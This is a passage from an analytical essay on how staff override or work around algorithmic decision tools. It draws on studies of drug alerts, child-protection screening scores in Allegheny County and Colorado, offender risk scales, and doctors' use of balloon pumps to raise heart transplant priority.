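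The second case is input adjustment, if the researchers' suspicion was correct. The third is compliance in form only, which theory predicts of bound assessors. It can do harm beyond the decision, because the next doctor may rely on those notes. We can't estimate how common such behaviour is from three studies out of ten. Hospitals where users accepted hard stops credited long preparation, user involvement in the design and quick changes after complaints. One hospital attributed its success to how rarely the block appeared. Agencies can't easily copy that condition, because assessors meet a binding tool in every case.

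High compliance with an alert can also hide harm to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of drug alerts, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But in one, surgical-site infections increased after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. The timing doesn't prove that the alert caused the increase, but a researcher who measured only whether surgeons shortened the courses would have missed it.

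Few trials follow patients as well as prescriptions, even for programs that check for drug interactions, which hospitals and pharmacies use almost everywhere. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* looked for controlled studies of these programs published between 1990 and the end of 2024 and found eight, seven of them randomised.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

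The easiest thing to count with soft stops is how often clinicians override them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 per cent. Prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024).

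Clinicians override well-targeted alerts less often. In 2020 Sanford Health, an American health system, introduced alerts for patients who are genetically slow to break down certain painkillers. The alert removes the painkiller by default and offers naproxen, which suits these patients. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37 per cent, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether the narrow target, the default or the ready alternative explains this rate.

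A single hospital-wide rate can hide large differences. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one specialist hospital, gives separate figures for three levels of alert.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
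| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Across all alert levels, the system intercepted about a third of the prescriptions it flagged, but no single level had a rate close to that. The differences between levels are not due only to the firmness of the alerts, because the levels were not assigned at random. The hospital had downgraded some categories of alert, such as those for prescriptions without a suitable diagnosis, to reminders. Prescribers might have ignored many of these at any level, and they might have corrected some of the most serious errors without a block.

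These rates don't show how many overrides were mistakes. To find that out, researchers have to judge each decision against the patient's circumstances, and they seldom do. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts that clinicians were free to dismiss. Ten reported an override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. In some of the studies behind those three reviews, clinicians judged the overrides against published criteria. Other studies did not explain how the overrides were judged.

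The best-known figures come from a 2014 review by Nanji and colleagues, which HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* summarises. The review covered 157,483 alerts from about two million drug orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts, just over half, and about half of the overrides were appropriate. Overriding these alerts was therefore about as accurate as following them would have been. The average covers very different alerts, though. Clinicians overrode 85 per cent of suggestions to substitute a drug from the approved list, where ignoring the advice may cost money but seldom endangers anyone.

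Ray and colleagues also point out that, in the same data, alerts about drug interactions had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. A hospital that looked for problems only among the alerts clinicians overrode most would therefore have missed the type whose overrides were most often inappropriate. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for AHRQ, the American government's health-care quality agency, also found that whether overrides were appropriate depended on the type of alert.

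Many writers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people stop attending to alerts because there are too many or because too few matter. This is plausible, but hospitals rarely test it. Ray and colleagues found only one review with a working definition of fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. They argue that fatigue should raise override rates for all kinds of alert, so wrong overrides should be most common among the most relevant alerts. If clinicians dismiss only one kind, they may have misjudged it or its design may be poor.

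They propose measuring a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. The declining response in Philadelphia looks like an example. But the trial recorded whether clinicians followed the alert, not whether their response was appropriate, and the same decline would have appeared if doctors had learnt when a patient needed both drugs.

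### Changing the advice by a limited amount

An agency could let assessors change the tool's result by a limited amount, such as up to two hours of home care a week, instead of allowing any change or none. Whether the limit helps depends on how large the tool's mistakes are compared with the assessors'.

In an invented case, the tool awards 10 hours to each of 100 applicants. Ninety need exactly that, but the other ten need 20 for a reason the form doesn't record. The awards are wrong by 100 hours in total. Assessors who can change awards freely spot five of the ten and raise them to 20 hours, which removes 50 hours of error. They also give 5 hours too many to nine of the 90 who need only 10, which adds 45. The total error falls to 95 hours.

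With a limit of 2 hours, the five good corrections remove only 10 hours of error, while the nine bad ones add 18. Total error rises to 108 hours, so the limit causes the assessors to make the awards worse overall, when before they had improved them.

| Total error in hours | Tool alone | Free adjustment | At most 2 hours either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applicants need 20 hours | 100 | 95 | 108 |
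| Ten applicants need 12 hours | 20 | 55 | 28 |

In the second row, the ten under-served applicants need only 12 hours. When the same assessors can make changes of any size, they nearly triple the error, and the limit prevents most of that increase. Limits therefore suit a tool that is often slightly wrong but rarely very wrong. They help least in broken-leg cases, where a small change is no use. An agency that imposed a limit would still need an exception route for the applicant who needs twice his award.

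A limit on how far assessors can change a score works differently again when the tool has cut-offs. Suppose a person needs 50 points for a higher level of care and assessors may add one point. An assessor could get the higher level for a man who scores 49 and wanders at night, but not for a man who wanders just as often and scores 40. The assessor's discretion would change the level of care only for people near a cut-off.

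An experiment on limits of this kind should therefore include both small and large errors by the tool. If the tool is never badly wrong, a tight limit will look better than it would in an agency where the form omits some applicants' needs. The experimenter also has to know the right answer, which is harder to establish for an award of care than for a forecast.

### When the advice is wrong

Drug alerts mostly expose one kind of failure, in which clinicians ignore a correct warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that a clinician dismisses a warning that could have prevented harm. Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow wrong advice.

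To test for automation bias, an experimenter needs cases where the advice is known to be wrong. She shows the advice to a randomly chosen group of participants and lets the others decide without it. Suppose clinicians make mistakes in 20 per cent of these cases without the advice and 40 per cent with it. The advice then raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. The 40 per cent figure alone would overstate the effect, because it includes mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway.

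Even a large effect does not show whether the advice is worth having. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and correct advice lowers the clinicians' error rate to 10 per cent.

| Who decides | Errors where the tool is right (900 cases) | Errors where the tool is wrong (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Tool alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinicians with the tool's advice | 90 | 40 | 130 |

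In this invented example, wrong advice doubles the clinicians' errors in the cases where it appears. Overall, clinicians with the tool still make far fewer errors than clinicians without it, but more than the tool would make by itself. A company could compare the first and third rows and advertise the tool as a success, and a critic could compare the second and third and say that the clinicians were making its results worse. An experiment has to measure all three to support either claim.

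The clinicians correct 60 of the 100 cases that the tool gets wrong, but they introduce 90 errors elsewhere. An agency might reasonably accept those errors if the 60 cases are the ones in which people come to serious harm, but it has less reason to if they are no more serious than the others.

The Philadelphia trial doesn't provide the data for a table like this, because nobody independently judged which of the 194 alerts were wrong for the patient. The four delays come closest to cases of wrong advice, but it is unclear whether the clinicians believed the message or only gave way to it. An experimenter could find out by having participants record their own opinion before and after the block appears. Participants whose opinion moved towards the tool's would have been persuaded, while those who entered the tool's answer but still disagreed with it would only have obeyed.

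### Randomising the power to override

The two Philadelphia trials have the advantage that they took place in working hospitals, lasted for months, and tested clinicians responsible for real patients. Volunteers who judge descriptions of invented patients on a screen for half an hour can't pick up the habits of a job or worry about a complaint, and they have no colleague to ask. Unlike assessors, they also don't meet the same families again or have an employer who may check their figures against other people's.

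Blocking a drug order, however, differs from refusing an award. In Philadelphia, the pharmacist could approve the antibiotic without taking it from anyone else. The block was also meant to prevent a known danger to the patient, so clinicians who complied could believe they were protecting him. An assessor who accepts a low score may be protecting a budget, and may feel less reason to comply. Hospital trials are therefore better evidence that a block changes what staff enter than of how an assessor would use the power to change an award.

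A direct test would randomly give some assessors, but not others, the power to override the tool. An independent panel would assess a sample of the same applicants without knowing the tool's or the assessor's decision, so that the researchers could tell good overrides from bad ones. The researchers would also need to collect item scores, appeals and requests for exceptions, since assessors who cannot override the tool might use these to influence the outcome instead.

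The shared budget creates a problem that drug trials don't have. If assessors who can override the tool award more hours and the agency cuts everyone else's to stay within budget, applicants in the control group get fewer hours because of the trial. The difference between the groups would then overstate how much overriding benefits applicants as a whole. Giving each group of offices its own budget would prevent this, and randomising whole offices would also stop assessors from passing difficult cases to colleagues who can override the tool.

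Some families would object that a random draw had decided whether their assessor could help them. An agency that planned to introduce overrides everywhere could partly answer this objection by using the draw only to decide which offices got them first. It would also need a rule for stopping the trial early, and a count of the people overrides had helped or protected from harm as well as those they had hurt. The Philadelphia board had a count only of people who had been hurt.

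## Case records where staff could override: child protection and risk assessment

Some of the best evidence on how well staff use the power to override comes from child protection hotlines. Hotline staff take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and must quickly decide whether to "screen in" a family, meaning send an investigator to the home. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless, intrusive investigation.

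### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 such calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate only if a report concerns neglect, truancy, parents' drug use or similar risks. These make up about four-fifths of the reports in the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

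Screeners have long been able to look up county records on everyone named in a call. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the county expected screeners to check these records but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners also never learnt what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

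In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. For each child, the first version estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years if it did. It used demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal records, behavioural health records and use of public benefits. The second version, from November 2018, dropped public benefits and added birth records, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

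The screen shows only the highest score across both forecasts and all the children in the call. If one child scores 9 for a new report and 7 for foster care, and her brother scores 12 and 16, staff see 16. An assessor using Washington's CARE codes the answers that produce the score, but this software takes nearly everything from databases, so a screener has few answers to adjust. She has, however, heard the caller's account.

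A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in". Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that, despite its name, this flag makes an investigation the default but does not oblige staff to open one. When staff have a choice about whether to investigate a call, the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides, so a screener needs the supervisor's agreement to set the flag aside.

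Supervisors used this power often. According to the county's figures, staff overrode the flag in 39 per cent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Cheng and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the children for whom staff had a choice were flagged.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county says staff use the score alongside their own experience and doesn't mention a mandatory screen-in. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a "high-risk protocol" that makes investigation the default unless a supervisor overrides it.

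The tool also faces legal scrutiny. NCCPR (2026), a campaign group that opposes it, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The suit names only people as defendants. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), published by Project Milk Carton, another critic of the tool, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has produced no public findings since it opened in 2022.

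### When the screen showed the wrong score

For a time, staff saw some wrong scores because a fault made database queries return zero instead of a count or a "yes". A family with a long record could therefore look like one with hardly any. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the correct scores and compared staff's decisions with both these and the displayed scores. Researchers could not ethically have set up this test themselves, because it would have meant showing staff false scores about real children.

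The team excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls with 27,575 records of individual children. Staff clearly took notice of the tool. They still screened in about 45 per cent of cases, probably because the county lacked the resources for more investigations, but they chose different ones. They had screened in 58 per cent of the cases that would have received the flag before the tool was introduced, and this rose to 71 per cent afterwards.

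Staff did not always follow the displayed score, though. When it was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. They sent cases that warranted the flag for investigation about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and treated those cases differently only at the top of the scale.

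Staff screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that showed the flag, and 57 per cent of those that showed it by mistake. These percentages allow a rough estimate of how good the overrides were. If staff screened in 71 per cent of the correctly flagged cases, the same rate as for all cases that should have shown the flag, then the overall 66 per cent is a weighted average of 71 and 57 per cent, and about 36 in every 100 flags were wrong.

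| Per 100 flagged cases | Staff screened in | Staff overrode the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag wrong (about 36) | 21 | 15 |
| Flag right (about 64) | 45 | 19 |

On this estimate, 15 of the 34 overrides removed a wrong flag and 19 removed a right one. The break-even rule requires more than half of overrides to be correct, so staff fell a little short. But the published percentages are rounded, so the true share of wrong flags could be anywhere between about 29 and 43 per cent, and staff could have met the rule or missed it within that range.

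The comparison also favours the tool, because it counts a flag as right if the model would have produced it from correct data, whether or not the child was in danger. If the caller's complaint turned out to be trivial, a supervisor could have had good reason to override such a flag. The test can show whether staff noticed bad data, but not whether they noticed when the model itself was wrong about a family.

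De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners did as well as they did because they could still open the original records, where the missing history was visible, and had learnt the job before the tool existed. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no record, so the families whose scores were too low had more in their files for screeners to notice. Screeners may not have realised that a score was wrong. A screener who reads the file and makes up her own mind will tend to agree with the correct score, because it comes from the same file. This protection could fade if new staff learn to rely on the score instead of the file.

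Investigators' later decisions give some independent support to the screeners' choices. Among screened-in cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those where the score was too low, and in 15 per cent of the rest. But investigators, like screeners, can see family history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an injury or a medical record would be.

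### Racial disparity with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues simulated removing the county's staff from the decision. Their rule screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labels high risk, and they compared the results with the decisions staff made using the tool from August 2016 to May 2018. The rule would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff screened in 62 per cent of Black children and 53 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

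The county later told the researchers that some of the records mixed up different children, and sent a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share screened in, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
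| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held. The simulated rule would have led to more investigations of both Black and white children, which explains part of the gap between them under the rule, but not all of it. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 1.16 times under staff decisions.

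Staff reduced the disparity only in comparison with a rule that the county has never used. Compared with their own decisions before the tool, shown in the first row of the table, the disparity hardly changed. The study is good evidence against automating the decision, but it gives little reason to think that staff using the tool were fairer than the staff had been without it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues make the before-and-after comparison with data from 2010 to 2020 and find a larger improvement. Before the tool, calls about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk calls, where investigation is often the default. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped to build the tool, so it would be useful for others to confirm the result. The result is consistent with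 the simulation, because a rule that would be more unequal than the staff if it decided alone can still make their decisions more equal when it serves as a default they can override.

Children in one group may face more danger, for instance through poverty, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Before the tool was introduced, this gap was still between 8.8 and 10.5 points.

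### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies rely on before-and-after comparisons, a fault and a simulation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw for each household determined whether staff would see a score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports, and all members had to agree on which families to investigate. They chose to investigate about 30 per cent. For households in the treatment group, someone looked up each child's score, from 1 to 20, that forecast removal to foster care within two years. For households in the control group, the same screen showed no score. Staff did not have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the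 cases where one was available.

The model used several hundred facts, and most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection. It had no information about the new allegation. Managers told staff that the score was a supplement and trained them with examples where following it would be wrong. For instance, state law required staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no record and therefore a low score.

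Grimon and Mills then tracked the children in statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Children in the treatment group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13.

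The injury figure is the most striking but is less certain than the index, with a p-value of 0.068. The share of children with extreme levels of harm fell by about 60 per cent, from 1.5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, but the researchers had not registered that test in advance. All six components moved in the right direction, and there was no effect for families whose scores staff had tried and failed to open.

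With the tool, staff made better choices about which families to investigate within each range of scores. Investigators found an existing injury in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent without the tool. The children whom staff decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm. Staff did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, so a county that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would have concluded that it did nothing.

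Grimon and Mills think the score freed staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. When teams had the tool, they mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all the benefits were in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This explanation fits the evidence but is still a guess about what happened in the meetings. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score reminded staff to consider the family's past. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, also found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match a score.

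The law ruled out a group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, so Grimon and Mills estimated what a binding tool would have done. They ranked the children by score, assumed that the agency would investigate the top 30 per cent, and made assumptions that favoured the tool wherever the outcome was unknown. Staff with the tool still did slightly better under most plausible assumptions about the benefit of an investigation, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and tool together beat the tool alone is therefore better supported for fairness than for safety. Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided staff investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

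They also looked at a milder rule, like Allegheny's, that would require an investigation above some threshold. Among children with the top score whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool, compared with 0.1 with it. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07), but it suggests that staff who could see the score had already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

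The results on race need more caution because only 170 of the children were Black, and some comparisons rest on groups of as few as 23. Earlier write-ups of the trial also reported statistically significant falls in the health gaps between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills have since traced that significance to an error in how they used their statistical software, and now say the falls can't be distinguished from zero. Allegheny County's evaluation summary, which cites an early version, lists the result as significant.

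### Overrides in offender risk scales

Prison and probation services have used risk scales with an override for much longer. An officer interviews the offender, reads his file and scores a set of items. The total puts him in a risk level, which affects how closely the service supervises him. If the officer thinks the level is wrong, she can change it with a "professional override". Research on these overrides has been less favourable than the studies of child protection. Officers have mostly used them to raise the level, and the new level has often predicted reoffending less well than the original score.

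An invented example shows how raising risk levels can have this effect. A scale places 100 people at medium risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 100 at high risk, of whom 60 reoffend. Officers then move 40 people from medium to high.

| | Reoffend at high risk | Reoffend at medium risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale alone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 points |
| Officers choose no better than chance | 72 of 140 (51%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 21 points |
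| Officers choose well: 24 of the 40 reoffend | 84 of 140 (60%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 50 points |

If officers choose at random whom to move from medium to high, the people they move will reoffend at about the medium rate, and the levels will become less informative. About 16 of the 40 would have to reoffend to keep the difference between the levels at 30 points, compared with the 12 expected from random choice. Officers need only modest skill to improve the scale, but they do need to know something relevant that the score has not already counted.

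Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied a widely used scale, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, and its override among people convicted of sexual offences, comparing them with other offenders from the same group. The summary of *The Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory*, a Criminal Justice and Behavior podcast about the study, reports that 44.1 per cent of the sexual offenders committed another offence of any kind. The scale predicted this reoffending about as accurately as it did for the other offenders.

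So an officer can't justify an override by arguing that the scale fails for sexual offenders in general. But if she fears one very serious offence, she may want close supervision even for someone who is unlikely to commit it. If he doesn't reoffend, a test of accuracy counts her override as an error, although she may have been right about the probability and given more weight to the harm. The break-even rule allows for this once it includes the harm from each kind of error, but most tests of overrides measure only predictive accuracy.

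### Why the two sets of findings differ

The most important difference is probably what information staff have that the tool lacks. In Colorado, staff had just heard the new allegation read out, and the tool had no information about it. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers deliberately leave some information to staff, so that people know what they are there to contribute. By contrast, an officer using a risk scale has already turned most of what she learnt in the interview into item scores. If the scale has an item on attitudes and she then raises the risk level because the man seemed hostile, she counts his hostility twice.

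In this respect, care assessment is closer to the offender scales, because assessors using CARE have already coded what they learnt. An assessor who overrides the total because the applicant seemed generally frail is probably repeating the mistake Meehl warned of. Overriding the total of 49 for the man who wanders at night is different, because it would add a new fact. The child protection studies support that kind of override much better than a general power to disagree.

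The direction of an override also affects the risk of blame. An officer who supervises a harmless man too closely will seldom hear about it, but she may face an inquiry if she is lenient and he commits a serious crime, so she has a reason to raise levels whatever the evidence. Supervisors in Allegheny overrode the flag to avoid investigating, which exposed them to blame if a child came to harm, so they presumably wanted a good reason first. The number of investigations also stayed about the same in both counties after the tool arrived. If a team can investigate only three families in ten, it can't investigate them all to be safe and has to decide which ones most need a visit.

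Care assessors never meet the people who would lose from a higher award, so if overrides were unlimited, awards might drift upwards, as ratings do when staff can override offender scales. Giving each office a fixed number of extra hours would make staff choose between cases, as hotline teams have to, but it would penalise offices with unusually needy applicants.

The researchers also measured different things. Studies of offender scales compare overrides with later reoffending. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared overrides with a corrected score and with investigators' decisions, and Grimon and Mills used hospital visits. Some of the disagreement could disappear if all the studies used the same kind of outcome, but that is hard because each decision affects what researchers can observe afterwards.

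### Outcomes for only one path

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. An agency's records contain the outcome (the "label") only for the option that someone chose. If a supervisor decides not to send an investigator, for example, the county has no record of what a visit would have found.

Investigators' files cannot show how many overrides left a child at risk, because they cover only the families who were investigated. Suppose supervisors investigate 66 of 100 flagged families and leave 34, as in Allegheny, and investigators find serious danger in half of the 66 homes. If serious danger is equally common in the other homes, 17 of the 34 overrides left a child at risk. If supervisors are good at recognising safe families, the number might be 3. The files would look the same in both cases. A new report about one of the 34 families would be a clue, but that depends on whether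 a teacher or neighbour happens to call again.

The problem also affects how designers build a tool and how researchers test it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* explains that Allegheny's model estimates whether an investigation will end with the child being removed from home. That outcome is a decision by the child protection system, so the model partly learns how the system tends to decide. If investigators are too quick to remove children from a certain kind of family, the model will give such families high scores, and later removals will make those scores seem accurate.

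Comparisons of accuracy are fragile for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues at first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5 per cent. On the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool alone and 50.4 per cent for staff using it. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which was more accurate. They add that the test measures how well staff predicted removals, which staff were not trying to do.

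One way researchers can reduce the problem is to compare the tool's cases with similar ones that it could not affect. In Allegheny County's evaluation, investigated families became 20 per cent less likely to have a case opened after the county introduced the tool. But the rate also fell by 18.4 per cent among abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The evaluation attributes the fall to other changes in policy rather than to the tool.

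Grimon and Mills had a better solution, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not the agency visited. Random assignment also made the two groups alike at the start. Children whom staff left alone came to less harm in the treatment group, most likely because staff had chosen better which children to leave alone. But much maltreatment never leads to a hospital visit. The trial also measured how well staff chose on average, so it can't show whether any particular decision to depart from the score was right.

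With offenders, the decision can change the outcome. If an officer raises a man's risk level and he doesn't reoffend, the closer supervision may have been unnecessary or it may have worked, so a good override can look like a mistake. Closer supervision also makes the service more likely to find out if he does break the law, which can make a poor override look justified.

Home care records have the same gap. Suppose an agency overrides the score of 49 and gives the man who wanders at night the higher level of care, and nobody finds him in the road again. No one could tell from his file whether the extra care kept him safe or whether a door alarm would have done as well. An agency could learn more by tracking falls, emergency admissions and moves into residential care for everyone who scores just below the cut-off, with or without an override. Assessors probably override the score for the people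 already in the most danger, so the agency would have to allow for that when comparing the two groups.

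## Case records where the result was fixed: changed answers and changed treatment

Staff who can't override a tool may still exercise judgement through the information they give it. Organ transplant records are a good place to look for this, because some waiting-list rules use a patient's treatment as an input, and the patient's own doctors choose that treatment.

### A heart pump that raises priority

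The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules, ranks adults waiting for a heart by urgency. In October 2018 it replaced its three levels with six, from status 1 (most urgent) to status 6. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board, explains that too many patients with very different risks of dying had ended up at the highest of the old levels.

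The change separated two common treatments for a failing heart. One is the intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter in the main artery that inflates and deflates to help the heart move blood. The other is inotropes, drugs given by drip that help the heart muscle pump. According to a table of the old and new rules in *Heart Transplantation*, a recent review, both treatments used to qualify hospital patients for the top level, though those on inotropes also had to be closely monitored. From 2018, the pump qualified patients for status 2, while high doses or combinations of inotropes qualified them for status 3.

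Under the wording in OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), a patient with the pump also had to be in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. Doctors normally had to record three measurements within one 24-hour period in the week before they inserted the pump: a systolic blood pressure below 90, a pressure above 15 in the blood vessels of the lungs, and a heart output below 1.8 litres a minute per square metre of body surface, or below 2.0 if the patient was already on inotropes. But doctors did not have to try inotropes first. For some patients they could defend either treatment, and the patient would get a heart sooner with the pump.

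In 2016, people who commented on OPTN's draft rules warned that hospitals would use the pump to move patients up the list, since it is easier to insert than other devices. The committee tightened the criteria but kept the pump in status 2, because pump patients were then dying on the waiting list about as often as others who would be in that status. A few months before the rules took effect, OPTN's ethics paper *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* examined the practice of escalating a patient's treatment to gain priority.

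Carmack reports that 13 per cent of patients had a balloon pump at the time of transplant before the change, and nearly 40 per cent afterwards. These figures probably overstate how much doctors changed their treatment. Suppose 100 people are waiting, 10 of them have pumps, and 30 hearts become available. If pumps give no priority, about 3 of the 30 recipients will have one. If patients with pumps go first, all 10 will get hearts, and the share of recipients with a pump will rise from 10 to 33 per cent even though doctors are treating patients as they did before.

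Figures from the start of the wait avoid this problem. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,567 adults who joined the list between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 who joined in the same months a year earlier. The share with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points and the share with exception requests by 12, while the share on low-dose inotropes fell by 18. Parker and colleagues also worked out which new status each of the earlier patients would have had. The actual share of candidates at Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than this predicted. Their method misses anyone who received a pump after joining the list, so it may understate the change.

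### Were the patients sicker?

Doctors might have used more pumps because their patients were sicker or because pumps had become more convenient, but either explanation should also apply to hospitals that do no transplants. On convenience, *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of treatments for people awaiting a heart, mentions that doctors can insert the pump through an artery in the upper body, which lets patients walk around while they wait.

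*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) made this comparison with 384 admissions to 14 cardiac intensive care units. All the patients were in shock from worsening heart failure. At seven American transplant centres, the share of patients who received a temporary device, such as a balloon pump, rose from 25.4 per cent before the new rules to 42.6 per cent after them. It stayed at about 24 per cent at the other seven units, which were in Canada or in American hospitals that don't do transplants.

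After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of receiving a device at the transplant centres were about 2.2 times as high as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). The study is small, and other hospitals may have started sending different patients to the transplant centres. But it is the best evidence that the rule changed treatment, because a general change in patients or technology should have affected both groups.

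Death rates support the same conclusion. Carmack cites a study by Hanff and colleagues of 3,638 status 2 candidates, 46 per cent of whom had qualified through a balloon pump. The balloon pump patients' death rate on the waiting list was closer to that of status 3 candidates than to that of patients on other status 2 devices. This is weaker evidence, because a pump that works should lower a patient's risk of dying.

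OPTN also checked how many pump patients had tried inotropes first. Of 2,206 registrations over three years, 17 per cent had earlier paperwork listing inotropes, and 35 per cent had them listed in a different set of records. Between 65 and 83 per cent would therefore have failed a rule requiring a trial of the drugs. Doctors had no such rule to satisfy at the time, so these figures do not show that all the pumps were unnecessary.

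OPTN's board approved that stricter rule in December 2023. Hospitals must now show that inotropes failed to stabilise the patient or caused a dangerous heart rhythm, though emergencies have a separate route. The rule took effect in September 2025, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual report on heart transplants, and OPTN (2025) blames the delay on federal review. Hospitals had responded to the original rule within months, but OPTN took almost seven years to correct it.

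### Exceptions that count before anyone reviews them

A hospital can also request an exception, which gives a patient a status whose criteria they do not meet. The doctor has to believe that the patient is as urgent a case as others at that status. The 2018 rules were partly meant to make such requests less common, but requests rose from 3.4 per cent in 2015–18 to 17.8 per cent in 2018–21, according to earlier research cited in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023). The share of heart recipients with an exception rose from 10 to 32 per cent.

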